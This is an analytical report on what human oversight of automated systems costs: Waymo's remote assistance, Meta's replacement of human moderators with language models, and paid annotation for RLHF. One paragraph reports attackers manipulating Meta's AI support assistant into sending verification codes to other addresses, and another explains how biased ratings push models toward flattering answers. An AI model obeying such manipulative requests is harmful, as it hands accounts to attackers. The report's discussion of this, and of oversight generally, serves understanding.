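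Sending the work abroad saves between $7 million and $12 million a year at the February scale, and the saving would grow with the fleet. A centre in the Philippines can also cover the American night during its own working day. McNamara's stated reasons are round-the-clock service and a backup if another centre fails, and CleanTechnica's *Waymo's Remote Operations Strategy Highlights Why the Philippines is a Critical Hub* (2026) connects the overseas team to the company's plans for expansion. All of these reasons could apply even if the service would be profitable with American staff.

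Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors owned, told CNBC that it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, compared with Waymo's one for every 43. Cruise looked far more dependent on labour when The New York Times reported in November 2023 that it had 1.5 workers per vehicle and that they intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. That ratio covered operations staff in general, so it is less comparable with Waymo's.

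These two ratios give very different costs. At Waymo's scale, one assistant on duty for every 20 cars would mean 3.8 minutes of labour per ride, or $1.89 at $30 an hour. If Waymo had 1.5 workers per vehicle, each on a 40-hour week, a ride would take 27 minutes of labour and cost $13.50. The second figure includes cleaners and mechanics, who can't do their jobs from Manila, so offshore wages would affect only part of it. The cost model that Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston published in *Transport Policy* in 2024 covers operating and labour costs as a whole, which is right for comparing a robotaxi with an ordinary taxi but too broad for pricing remote assistance.

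### Growth since February

Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week by November 2026, according to Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, counts 13 metropolitan areas in September and notes that Waymo does not disclose its exact fleet size. Neither source gives an updated number of agents. If Waymo still had 70 on duty, labour per ride would have fallen to 1.4 minutes. If the team had grown in proportion to rides, about 88 agents would be on duty and the cost per ride would be unchanged. The February baseline is also slightly uncertain, because Waymo reported more than 450,000 weekly trips in a January filing, and at that volume labour per ride is 1.6 minutes.

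California's regulator publishes data closer to a review rate. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 161,824 remote-assistance stops in the third quarter of 2026. That is about 4 per 100 rides, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles.

The rate per mile was the same in the second quarter, but Waymo drove 18% more miles for 3% fewer rides, so the number of stops per ride rose by about a fifth. Nearly half the miles had no passenger aboard, and an empty car can get stuck behind a delivery van as easily as a full one. McNamara told Markey that better software had materially reduced requests per mile over time. Two flat quarters don't refute that claim, which covers all requests and a longer period, but they show that the review rate per ride can rise even when the software is getting no worse.

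Hubbard's count probably leaves out most requests. Waymo (2026) explains in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) that the commission defines a stoppage event as a stop of at least two minutes in which the vehicle cannot proceed without outside help, so an exchange that lasts a few seconds would not qualify. Waymo also objects that some stops count as assisted when the car might have started moving again without the agent, and that only an expert reviewing each case could tell which ones.

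The count still gives some idea of how agents spend their time. At California's rate, the 4 million miles that Waymo drove each week in February would have produced about 19,600 stops, or one for every 36 minutes of paid agent time. Drawing a path around a parked lorry takes much less than that, so most of the time must go on shorter requests, emergencies, routine checks and waiting. If agents spend much of it waiting, reducing the help that cars need won't shrink the team by the same proportion, because Waymo has to keep people available for busy periods.

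### When every car needs help at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, but some sent a request for confirmation to remote staff and waited at the junction for a reply. By about 5 p.m., requests far exceeded the usual volume and replies were taking longer than normal. Some cars sat at the junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it in most areas the next day.

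During the outage, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Ordinary traffic caused some of these stops. The car eventually drove on in over 96% of cases, and people had to retrieve it in the rest.

A remote assistance team can quickly run out of people. If 800 cars each reached a dark junction every three minutes, and each answer took 15 seconds, 67 agents would be needed to answer requests without a break. That is almost as many as Waymo had on shift worldwide two months later. Doubling the team to prepare for such an evening would add $0.56 to the cost of every ride with the current mix of staff, or $0.88 with American staff.

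Waymo responded mainly by changing the system. It added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dead signals, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there need fewer confirmations. Of the five responses, this combines a brief withdrawal of the service with automation, and Waymo used both despite having cheap Philippine labour. Zoox, which has only American staff, told Markey it has similar options. When its team is busy, it can bring in more people, transfer sessions to another centre, or reduce the number of robotaxis available.

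### The school bus in Austin

An onshore agent made the best-documented mistake in remote assistance. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent the agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the arms were still out. It didn't hit anyone.

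This account comes from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) places the agent in Novi, Michigan. Markey's office had asked whether the agent held an American licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. The location rules out a link to the Philippines and makes a missing American licence an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't explain the agent's answer. The preliminary account leaves out what the agent saw on the screen and how long the agent took, so readers can't tell whether the agent failed for lack of information, time or competence.

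The agent had the fourth condition, power over the outcome, because the car had stopped and requested help, and the agent's "No" let it move again. This shows a limit to the industry's assurance that vehicles reject bad advice. A car can reject a path with a cyclist in it because its sensors detect the cyclist, but it has much less basis for rejecting an answer about what a scene means, since its uncertainty about the scene was the reason for the request.

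The human drivers of five other vehicles also passed the bus that morning, including one who followed the Waymo car. But Waymo's cars had illegally passed Austin school buses before. Texas officials had counted at least 19 cases since the start of the school year when Waymo issued a recall in December, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). The recall updated the software of 3,067 vehicles, and the January incident came about a month later. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another pass on 25 March.

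A single error by an agent in Michigan shows that paying American wages would not have prevented this kind of mistake, but it can't show whether American agents are more or less accurate than Philippine ones. Koopman argues that the useful test is whether the robotaxi and its assistant are acceptably safe together. In Austin, the two together did worse than the car would have done by staying where it was.

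Agents in Novi also do work that Waymo would find harder to send abroad. According to NTSB investigators, after a Waymo car hit a student pedestrian in Santa Monica, an agent in Novi called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. The student reported minor injuries. This work involves American emergency services and a shaken person at the scene, and it is more urgent than routine questions about traffic cones.

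### Machines that need more help

The wage gap matters little to Waymo because each agent covers many cars. If one person covers n machines, the labour cost per machine-hour is that person's hourly cost divided by n. The table uses $8 and $30 an hour for every example, regardless of what the workers earned.

| Machines per person | Example | At $8 an hour | At $30 an hour | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
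| 50 | Shelf-stocking robots in Japan | $0.16 | $0.60 | $0.44 |
| 43 | Waymo, February 2026 | $0.19 | $0.70 | $0.51 |
| 20 | Cruise, 2023, at the upper end | $0.40 | $1.50 | $1.10 |
| 3 | Kiwibot delivery robots, 2019 | $2.67 | $10.00 | $7.33 |
| 1 | A machine that someone watches throughout | $8.00 | $30.00 | $22.00 |

The importance of the cost gap between offshore and American staff depends on how much the machine earns. At $20 a ride, Waymo's February figures imply revenue of about $16 an hour for each car in the fleet, including the hours when it is parked. At Waymo's ratio of cars to staff, the gap between an entirely offshore team and an entirely American one is about 3% of that revenue. With three cars per person, it would be nearly half. Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* (2026) notes that Chinese regulators long required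 roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles, though they have since loosened the rule. Under such a rule, where the staff are located could determine whether a robotaxi business makes money.

Delivery robots bring in much less money than taxis. In 2019 the San Francisco Chronicle reported that Kiwibot's sidewalk robots in Berkeley, California, relied on people in Colombia who sent them a new waypoint every five to ten seconds. Each worker could handle up to three robots and earned less than $2 an hour. Help that frequent is close to remote driving, even if the robot steers itself between waypoints. If each robot made one delivery an hour for a $5 fee and each worker handled three robots, labour would cost a little over half the fee at a wage of $8 an hour and twice the fee at $30. At the higher wage, Kiwibot would have had to withdraw the robots or make them much more independent.

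Robots in Japanese convenience stores have fewer human overseers per machine. Rest of World reported in 2025 that staff in Manila, working for a company called Astro Robotics, each monitored about 50 robots that restock drinks shelves in Japan. The robots made mistakes, such as dropping a bottle, about 4% of the time. The worker then took over with a virtual-reality headset and controllers, which is remote operation rather than remote assistance. The job paid between $250 and $315 a month.

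The 4% probably refers to restocking attempts, with long idle periods in between. It can't be a share of each robot's time, because 50 robots would then keep two people busy constantly. If it does refer to attempts, one person can cover many shops, and labour at $8 an hour costs only 16 cents per robot-hour. With a worker in Japan, at a loaded cost of $15 an hour, that would rise to 30 cents, or about $3.40 more per robot per day. A shop could probably afford this if the robot saved half an hour of a clerk's time a day. Offshore labour saves money here too, but having each person cover many robots saves more.

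Drive-through ordering does not benefit from the ratio in this way if a person follows each conversation. TechSpot reports that remote workers in the Philippines oversaw most of the orders taken through Presto, whose software takes spoken orders at American restaurants. Two minutes of a worker's attention costs 27 cents at $8 an hour and $1 at $30. A restaurant employee at the American rate of $30 could take the order for the same $1, so software overseen by workers at that rate would save nothing on orders that a person has to follow. As with the shop cameras that people in Antananarivo watched, most of the saving comes from the wage gap until the software needs less help.

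A company with enough capital can pay American wages even at the worst ratio of workers to vehicles. TechSpot, covering the February 2026 hearing, reported that Tesla's robotaxis still had a human monitor inside each vehicle. Tesla could treat that as a development cost and hope to remove the monitors later. A smaller company may not be able to pay American wages through those early years, so whether its product improves enough to need little help could depend on offshore labour. Waymo's present costs are therefore a poor guide to how much a new robot company depends on cheap labour.

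### What the companies have not disclosed

The CPUC expanded its requirements for incident and stoppage reports in its *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles*. *Millions of Trips, 'Waymo' Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) describes the public versions of these reports as highly redacted because the operators claim confidentiality. Hubbard's count of stops partly fills this gap for Waymo in California, but it doesn't separate requests that needed a person from those the car would have resolved on its own. The CPUC's programme covers passenger services, so it offers no comparable record for delivery or shop robots.

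Waymo also withholds its ratio of agents to vehicles under different conditions. The worldwide average of 43 cars per agent includes parked cars and quiet hours, so it is a poor guide to how long a request waits on a busy Friday evening. The price Waymo pays its Philippine vendors is not public either, although the estimates above suggest that even a large error in the assumed price would change the estimated cost of a ride by only cents.

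Error rates by centre would be more useful than any of the cost data. They would show whether the American licence requirement leads to better answers, and whether moving all the work onshore would make passengers safer. Waymo already checks samples of its agents' work, so it probably has most of the data. It could also publish how often its cars reject an agent's suggestion, and how often the rejected suggestion was wrong. The first figure is hard to interpret without the second, because a low rejection rate could mean that agents give good advice or that the software accepts bad advice.

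## Content moderation on large platforms

A robotaxi company can pay for an agent's help out of a $20 fare, but a social media post earns its platform only a tiny amount of advertising money. The cost of human oversight therefore depends mainly on how many posts people review. Meta is now sharply reducing that number. Its vendors employ some of the lowest-paid overseers anywhere, so the change is a good test of whether low wages are enough to keep companies using human reviewers.

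### How a post reaches a reviewer

Posts reach Meta's contractors either when the software cannot resolve them and queues them or when users report them, according to Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators*.

Reporting a post doesn't guarantee that anyone will look at it. In March 2020 Facebook was short of moderators because of the pandemic, and it warned that software would sort users' reports and that people would never see some of them. Three years later, Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023) found that the company was still not fully reviewing what users flagged. Moderators' wages had not risen, but Facebook had lost hours of review, roughly as a client with a fixed budget would if wages rose. It reviewed less, automated part of the work, and did not fully reverse either change.

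If the platform removes a post, its author can appeal. At Meta, a person has usually decided the appeal, according to Економічна правда's *Facebook прискорює заміну людської модерації штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian account of Financial Times reporting. Users in the EU can then go to an independent dispute body. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) lists Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube among the platforms it covers. The centre hears complaints about posts left up as well as posts taken down.

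Appeals Centre Europe received nearly 10,000 disputes in the period covered by its first transparency report, and over three quarters of its decisions went against the platform, according to TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. This share is not an error rate for moderation in general, because people only dispute decisions they think are wrong, and the centre also ruled for the user when a platform failed to send it the disputed content.

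At most of these steps, the platform chooses how much work reaches a person. Suppose users publish a billion posts a day and the software sends 1% of them to people, who spend 20 seconds on each post. That is about 55,600 hours of work a day, or nearly 7,000 people on eight-hour shifts. An engineer can halve the number of people needed by changing a setting so that the software sends only 0.5%, and users can't see the change.

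### Headcounts and languages

Meta's figure of more than 15,000 reviewers dates from January 2022. The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI*, which covers the company's 2026 plans, refers only to thousands of contractors and names one of the vendors, Accenture.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to publish more detail, including the number of reviewers for each official EU language. INACH, a network of groups that monitor online hate, collected Meta's figures from the 2024 and 2025 reports. The last column of the table assumes that everyone works 40 hours a week and that shifts cover day and night evenly.

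| Language | Meta's reviewers | Average on duty at any hour |
|---|---|---|
| English | 212 | 50 |
| Dutch | 154 | 37 |
| Czech | 63 | 15 |
| Croatian | 56 | 13 |
| Bulgarian | 55 | 13 |
| Danish | 39 | 9 |
| Estonian | 6 | 1.4 |

These figures cover Facebook and Instagram together, so adding the two platforms' reports would count the same people twice. Meta (2025) acknowledges in its Facebook report for the first half of 2025 that it could not always separate the two platforms. The seven languages in the table account for 585 people, under 4% of the 2022 total. Most of the rest presumably work in other languages or are not included in the EU count.

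With six Estonian reviewers, Meta can keep slightly more than one person on duty around the clock, before allowing for holidays. A wage rise would hardly matter here, since even at $40 an hour all six would cost about $500,000 a year. Meta also cannot save much by moving the work to Accra, because most Estonian speakers live in or near Estonia. Wage differences between countries matter far more for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, which people speak in both rich and poor countries.

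Some languages have even less moderation coverage. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* examines gaps in X's moderation workforce. The affected languages account for an average of 31% of tweets in countries where they are official. A language can therefore lack adequate human review even when offshore labour is cheap.

The newest DSA reports cover the second half of 2025 and are the first to follow a common template. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares them with the EU's public database, where platforms must log a statement of reasons for each moderation action. All eight platforms studied had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency or completeness. X took a median of 31 days to log an action and TikTok almost 18. YouTube reported 47 million monthly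 users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents.

Earlier research that Trujillo and colleagues cite found that Facebook, Instagram and X reported heavy use of fully automated moderation in their periodic reports, but did not describe the actions as fully automated in their database entries. This is a more serious problem for measuring oversight, because an outsider who wanted to know how many removals a person had approved would get a different answer from each source.

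### The cost at onshore wages

If 15,000 reviewers each work 2,080 hours a year, the platform buys 31.2 million hours of work. The table shows what those hours would cost at several hourly rates, alongside Meta's 2024 revenue of about $164.5 billion for comparison.

| Loaded hourly cost | Annual cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50, the rate Sama charged OpenAI in 2021 | $390 million | 0.24% |
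| $25 | $780 million | 0.47% |
| $40, about double an American moderator's wage | $1.25 billion | 0.76% |
| $60 | $1.87 billion | 1.14% |

Going from the first rate to the third would cost Meta an extra $858 million a year, about 1.4% of its $62 billion profit. This probably overstates the increase, since some of the 15,000 reviewers already work in rich countries, but it would understate it if Meta now has many more reviewers than in 2022. Either way, Meta could afford onshore staff for the amount of checking it has been paying for.

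Moderation is harder for smaller platforms to afford because the number of languages they must cover does not shrink with their income. In the simulation by Tonneau and colleagues, preventing most exposure to hate on Twitter in eight languages would have cost almost 8% of the company's revenue.

The eight platforms logged about 630 million actions in the EU database in the second half of 2025. If a person spent 20 seconds confirming each one, the work would take 3.5 million hours and require about 3,400 full-time reviewers across all eight companies. It would cost $44 million at $12.50 an hour and $140 million at $40. A careful two-minute check would cost six times as much.

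So the platforms could pay people to confirm every removal in Europe, even at European wages. Finding harmful posts that software has missed is much more expensive, because a reviewer has to look at many harmless posts for each harmful one.

### Meta's move from vendors to models

In May 2025, Meta wrote in a quarterly report that language models were beginning to outperform people in "select policy areas", according to WYSU (2025), an American public radio station. On 19 March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced AI systems across its apps "over the next few years" and rely less on outside vendors. People would still decide the riskiest cases, such as appeals over disabled accounts and reports to the police.

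Meta reported that in early tests the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. They also stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details, none of which review teams had caught. Meta said the systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before.

Meta said it would switch to the systems once they "consistently perform better" than its current methods. The Star, republishing a Bloomberg story, used the same words but presented the improvement as already achieved.

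Three months later, the Financial Times cited four people familiar with the plan who said that language models had taken over about half of Meta's human review requests, according to 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese account of the story. Meta planned to reduce human review further by the end of the year, possibly by more than 90% for some types of content, and expected to save billions of dollars a year.

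Accounts disagree about when this happened. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates the first half of the replacement to 2025, but Економічна правда and 凤凰网科技, which both published on 25 June 2026, say "this year". The later date also fits Meta's announcement, which still described early tests in March. The replacement therefore seems to have taken place in the first half of 2026, much faster than a plan for "the next few years" suggested.

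The 50% figure came from unnamed sources, and the 90% target applies only to certain types of content. Social Media Today wrongly attributes the first to Meta itself and treats the second as the target for nearly all content. Both percentages refer to work that would otherwise have gone to a person, which was already a small part of all moderation decisions.

Halving the number of requests people handle may not halve their hours. If half the requests take a person 20 seconds each and the other half take 60, having models handle the quicker half cuts human work by only a quarter.

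The reported savings are hard to explain by low-paid labour alone. Replacing all 15,000 reviewers at $12.50 an hour would save $390 million. To save $2 billion at that rate, Meta would have to replace about 77,000 full-time workers. Perhaps it has far more reviewers than it had in 2022, or pays vendors much more than OpenAI paid Sama. The estimate may also include other costs, since the plan covers the review of advertisements as well as posts. If most of the savings come from replacing expensive staff in rich countries, the estimate is weaker evidence about what happens to cheap labour.

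heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* reports that the first job losses will come mainly at vendors whose contracts Meta does not renew. Meta trained the models replacing these workers partly on reviewers' own past decisions in appeals.

### What Meta's accuracy figures mean

Meta denies that it is doing this to save money. It told the Financial Times that language models make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and catch 10% more violations. If both figures are right, people no longer have the greater accuracy that could justify their cost in the brand-safety test. A reviewer who is less accurate than the model is worth keeping only if they also cost less, which is unlikely when the model is small.

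The improvement is modest, however. Suppose reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. If "mistakes" means wrongful removals, the model would correctly remove 990 posts instead of 900 and wrongly remove 87 instead of 100. The share of removals that are wrong would fall from 10% to about 8%.

An average can also hide areas where models do worse than people. Suppose people make equal numbers of mistakes in five policy areas. If models make 60% fewer mistakes in one of them, as Meta found for sexual solicitation, and 13% fewer overall, they make on average just over 1% fewer in the other four. They could easily make more mistakes than people in some of those four. Results for each policy and language would show whether they do, but Meta gives only the average and a few of its best cases.

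The comparison also depends on which people the models have to outperform. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares a model's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers" and deploys the model only when it outperforms current methods. Those methods may include a moderator with 20 seconds to judge a video, who is easier to outperform than the same person with a minute and some knowledge of the case. If a platform has paid for hurried checks for years, it has made its human reviewers easier to outperform, and a model can pass this test without matching what people could do under better conditions.

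*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta gave the Guardian the same two figures in November and attributed them to its "latest tests". By then Meta had told staff to stop using Google's Gemini for moderation and switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Meta may have repeated the earlier result, since two different models would be unlikely to produce identical averages.

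### Employees' objections

One insider told the Financial Times that Meta's moderation models still remove or hide harmless posts and that there is too little oversight for such a fast rollout, The Decoder reports. Other staff complained that Meta doesn't adequately measure how the models perform. Meta rejects that criticism.

Employees made similar complaints in the Guardian's November report. They said that the systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and that users now find it harder to get a wrong decision reversed. One employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that layoffs cut some groups by half or two thirds, whereas in Dupré's account of the same story, some teams have half or two thirds of their staff left. The accounts differ considerably,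 but both describe deep cuts.

These employees have seen the system from the inside, but they also have reasons to oppose cuts to their own departments. They notice the failures that reach them, but nobody complains when a model catches a violation that a tired reviewer would have missed. Their account and Meta's average could both be true if the models are better at scams in English and worse at political satire in Turkish.

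Outside data on takedowns is inconclusive. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times the earlier rate. The count covers only cases the group knows about, so it may have grown partly because more people reported to it. It also doesn't separate wrongful takedowns from justified ones.

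In 2026, attackers took over about 20,000 Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant to send verification codes to another email address, according to Social Media Today. Meta has since fixed the flaw. The assistant handled customer support rather than moderation, but a model reviewer could have the same weakness. Average accuracy does not capture the danger that attackers can repeat a successful trick on a model until somebody notices, whereas the next human agent might not be fooled.

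### Independent checks

The Oversight Board comes closest to an independent check. Meta created the board to rule on difficult moderation cases and pays for it through a trust. When Meta announced its plan, the board's co-chairs welcomed the possible benefits, including better coverage of neglected languages and fewer people having to watch horrific material. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues also asked Meta to publish its test results and show how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones.

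By October the Oversight Board had early, confidential access to the new system. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the board announces a study that will draw on this access and asks the public how best to audit such systems. It has not yet published its findings. Its report will be more useful if it includes error rates, because readers could not check the 13% figure against general guidance for the industry.

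Appeals Centre Europe's data could provide a rougher check. Its latest report covers April 2025 to March 2026, the month Meta announced the change, so it can serve as a baseline. If the centre overturns a much larger share of Meta's decisions in the following year, while its results for TikTok and YouTube stay about the same, that would support the employees' account. The comparison should exclude default rulings, because they reflect how well a platform responds to the centre.

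Tonneau and colleagues and Zefr got less favourable results from models, which gives some reason to doubt Meta's figures. But both used older models, and neither had access to Meta's rules or the history of its reviewers' decisions, so they can't show that the figures are wrong.

### Why low wages did not keep reviewers in place

Meta's vendors paid some moderators a few dollars an hour at most, yet Meta is replacing them. Low wages were not enough to preserve human review of ordinary posts, though they may have delayed automation for years. At American wages, moderation might have involved fewer people from the start.

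The change also weakens one argument against better pay. If models will replace moderators within a year or two at any plausible wage, keeping pay low does little to protect their jobs. A raise could still speed up the change where a model is only slightly cheaper than a moderator, such as for long videos or languages with few speakers.

Other platforms have kept people at different points in the moderation process. Pinterest, for example, does not let its labelling model remove posts. GLAAD, an American LGBTQ advocacy group, wanted platforms to go further and use AI only to flag posts for a person to review, according to Futurism's *Suspicious Compliance*. Meta could have added its new models to its existing teams in this way, so its decision to cut the teams suggests that cost played some part, however accurate the models are.

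The people who remain at Meta will do two main kinds of oversight. Some will test the models and monitor their performance, which takes few people. If models make 10 million decisions a day and 5% are wrong, a random sample of 10,000 will usually give the error rate to within half a percentage point. At 20 seconds each, checking the sample takes seven people. Doing the same for each of 100 languages takes about 700, still a small fraction of 15,000. But sampling only measures the error rate and leaves nearly all of the 500,000 wrong decisions uncorrected.

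Other people will decide appeals and the most serious cases. Wages matter less for this work because it involves fewer decisions. A tenth of the old workforce, employed in-house at $80 an hour, would cost $250 million a year, which is less than 15,000 contractors would cost at Sama's rate. Meta says it will strengthen its internal teams, so the remaining jobs may be better paid and closer to headquarters. Human oversight of these cases would no longer depend on the gap between offshore and in-house wages.

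Appeals mostly correct mistaken removals, because someone who loses an account has a strong reason to complain. When a model wrongly leaves up a threat, its author has no reason to appeal and the target may not have seen it. If the target does report it, another model may determine whether a person reads the report. A platform can therefore keep human reviewers for its highest-stakes formal decisions while removing them from cases where the stakes are just as high for other users.

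It is hard to say how much of this is due to cost. Meta was cutting staff far beyond moderation. Its leadership had decided to shrink teams by 60% before Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, changed his mind, according to a Reuters investigation summarised in *The Pulse* (Klaric, 2026). The company is also spending heavily on AI, and heise reports that informants see the savings as a way to help pay for it.

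At about the same time, in January 2025, Meta loosened its rules on hate speech about immigration, sexual orientation and gender identity, as Fortune (2025) reported. It also focused its automatic searches on illegal and severe content. With fewer posts forbidden, there is less to review, even if models never improve. Error rates from before and after the change are also hard to compare, because the rules no longer cover some of the most disputed cases. Meta did not change its rules again as part of the March 2026 plan, so this problem is smaller for comparisons within 2026.

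Lawsuits by moderators in Kenya and Ghana gave Meta another reason to rely on fewer of them. A company might pay more for automated review to avoid being sued over moderators' trauma. In that case, the loaded hourly cost understates what offshore moderators cost Meta, because it leaves out legal fees, settlements and bad publicity.

The order in which Meta replaces its teams could help separate these motives. If cost matters most, Meta would first replace reviewers in expensive countries, such as those who work in Danish or Dutch. If quality matters most, it would start where its models outperform people by the widest margin, regardless of wages. If avoiding lawsuits matters most, it would start with the teams who watch the most violent material, even where wages are low. Meta's next DSA reports will show how many reviewers remain for each European language, but they will not cover reviewers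 in Accra.

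## Annotation and evaluation of AI models

A platform pays for moderation post by post, but a developer can collect an annotator's judgement once and use it to train a model that answers millions of people. Even a high hourly wage adds little to the cost of each answer, so wages should matter less in annotation than in moderation. In 2026, developers are offering some annotators more per hour than Sama's junior labellers in Nairobi earned in a month.

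### How ratings steer a language model

At first a language model only predicts the next word of a text, and it may follow a question with more questions, as a web page might. Developers turn it into an assistant partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually has four steps:

1. People write good answers to sample prompts, and the developer trains the model to imitate them.
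2. The model produces several answers to a new prompt, and people choose the better one.
3. The developer trains a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts people's choices.
4. The language model generates fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely.

The reward model's scores normally have to fit this formula:

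P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of two answers. If the scores are equal, raters should split evenly. If A leads by one point, they should choose it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by two, about 88%.

People rate only a sample of answers, and a reward model trained on their ratings scores the rest. If hurried raters favour long or flattering answers, the reward model overrates such answers and further training produces more of them. Developers penalise the model being trained for drifting too far from its starting version, which limits the damage but doesn't correct the ratings.

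A few annotators can have a large effect on a model. According to OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, ChatGPT's predecessor, about 40 contractors ranked answers to some 33,000 prompts. Raters preferred the resulting model to GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest groups among the contractors who answered a survey, so some of this labour may have been cheap, but the work hardly depended on low wages. Forty people working full time for a year would cost about $1 million at the $12.50 an hour that Sama charged, and $2 million at $25.

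### Where people and models now work

The labs don't publish a breakdown of who does what. The table is a rough picture from job descriptions and the labs' own papers.

| Stage | What the developer needs | Who tends to supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers | Answers for the model to imitate | Paid experts, and other models |
| Comparisons | A choice between two answers | Generalists for tone and everyday usefulness, experts for technical answers, model reviewers for compliance with written rules |
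| Rubrics | A checklist of what a good answer contains | Paid experts |
| Scoring during training | A score for each attempt | Reward models, model reviewers with rubrics, automatic tests |
| Evaluation | Evidence of what the trained model gets wrong | Experts, generalists and model reviewers |

Rubrics, which describe in detail what counts as doing a job well, are the newest of these products. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature about people who train AI, explains why developers want them. Models could learn programming by trial and error because a computer can check whether code runs, but it has no such test for a financial analysis or an advertisement. AI companies have therefore paid professionals billions of dollars to write rubrics.

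The feature follows Katya (a pseudonym), a writer who had lost marketing work to AI and answered an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more. The work came from Mercor, a San Francisco vendor. Several hundred people on the project were inventing questions that a user might ask, writing an ideal answer to each, and listing the criteria that made it ideal. A single task took hours, and someone later in the process checked the result.

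A model reviewer can apply one rubric to thousands of answers. The cost of each score is then

h × w / n + m

where h is the hours it takes to write the rubric, w the billed rate, n the number of answers scored and m the model's own cost per answer. Suppose a lawyer who costs $600 an hour takes four hours over a rubric, and a model uses it to score 1,000 attempts. The lawyer's time adds $2.40 to each score. Having the same lawyer read every attempt for five minutes would cost $50 each. With a $12.50 generalist the rubric would add only 5 cents, but if the generalist's idea of a good contract is wrong, the model will apply the mistake a thousand times.

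### Spending on human data and on computing

The largest estimates of what human data is worth are for text that nobody paid for. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what it would cost to pay people to write the training text for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024 from scratch. At an assumed writing speed of 30 words a minute and a wage of $3.85 an hour, the text would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model.

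At 1,800 words an hour, a trillion words take about 556 million hours. The total cost is proportional to the wage, so readers can recalculate it using the rates from earlier sections.

| Hourly wage | Cost of a trillion words | Multiple of the training cost |
|---|---|---|
| $1.22, Egyptian platform workers | $0.7 billion | 3 to 320 |
| $3.85, Kandpal and Raffel's assumption | $2.1 billion | 10 to 1,000 |
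| $15, American data workers | $8.3 billion | 39 to 3,900 |
| $45, Katya's advertisement | $25 billion | 120 to 12,000 |

Even at Egyptian platform pay, writing the training text would cost more than the computing for every model in that range. This comparison bears on what developers owe to writers, but it has little to do with oversight. The people who wrote web pages weren't checking a model, and developers took most of the text without paying them. If developers had had to pay, they would presumably have trained on far less.

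Spending on annotation is much smaller and harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models*, from 2024, divides development costs among hardware (47% to 67%), research staff (29% to 49%) and energy (2% to 6%), with no separate figure for purchased human data. Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, tried to estimate this spending by adding up the 2024 revenues of labelling vendors, including Scale AI and Mercor. The total was about 3.1 times the computing costs of six leading models.

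That ratio overstates the relative cost of labelling, because it compares the vendors' whole revenue with the cost of only the final training runs of a few models. It leaves out failed runs, experiments and the computers themselves. Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold in a year, mainly because of Mercor. That can't be right for the industry's total. Scale alone had revenue of about $870 million in 2024, and if the whole industry took in $2 billion that year, an 88-fold rise would mean it took in just $23 million in 2023. The number makes more sense as an average of companies' growth rates, in which a company that started from almost nothing counts as much as Scale.

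They also offer two examples. MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model, cost about $500,000 in computing and used roughly 140,000 training samples. At an assumed $100 a sample, the data would cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing. SkyRL-SQL, which writes database queries, needed $360 of computing and 600 annotations. At the same assumed price, the annotations would cost $60,000.

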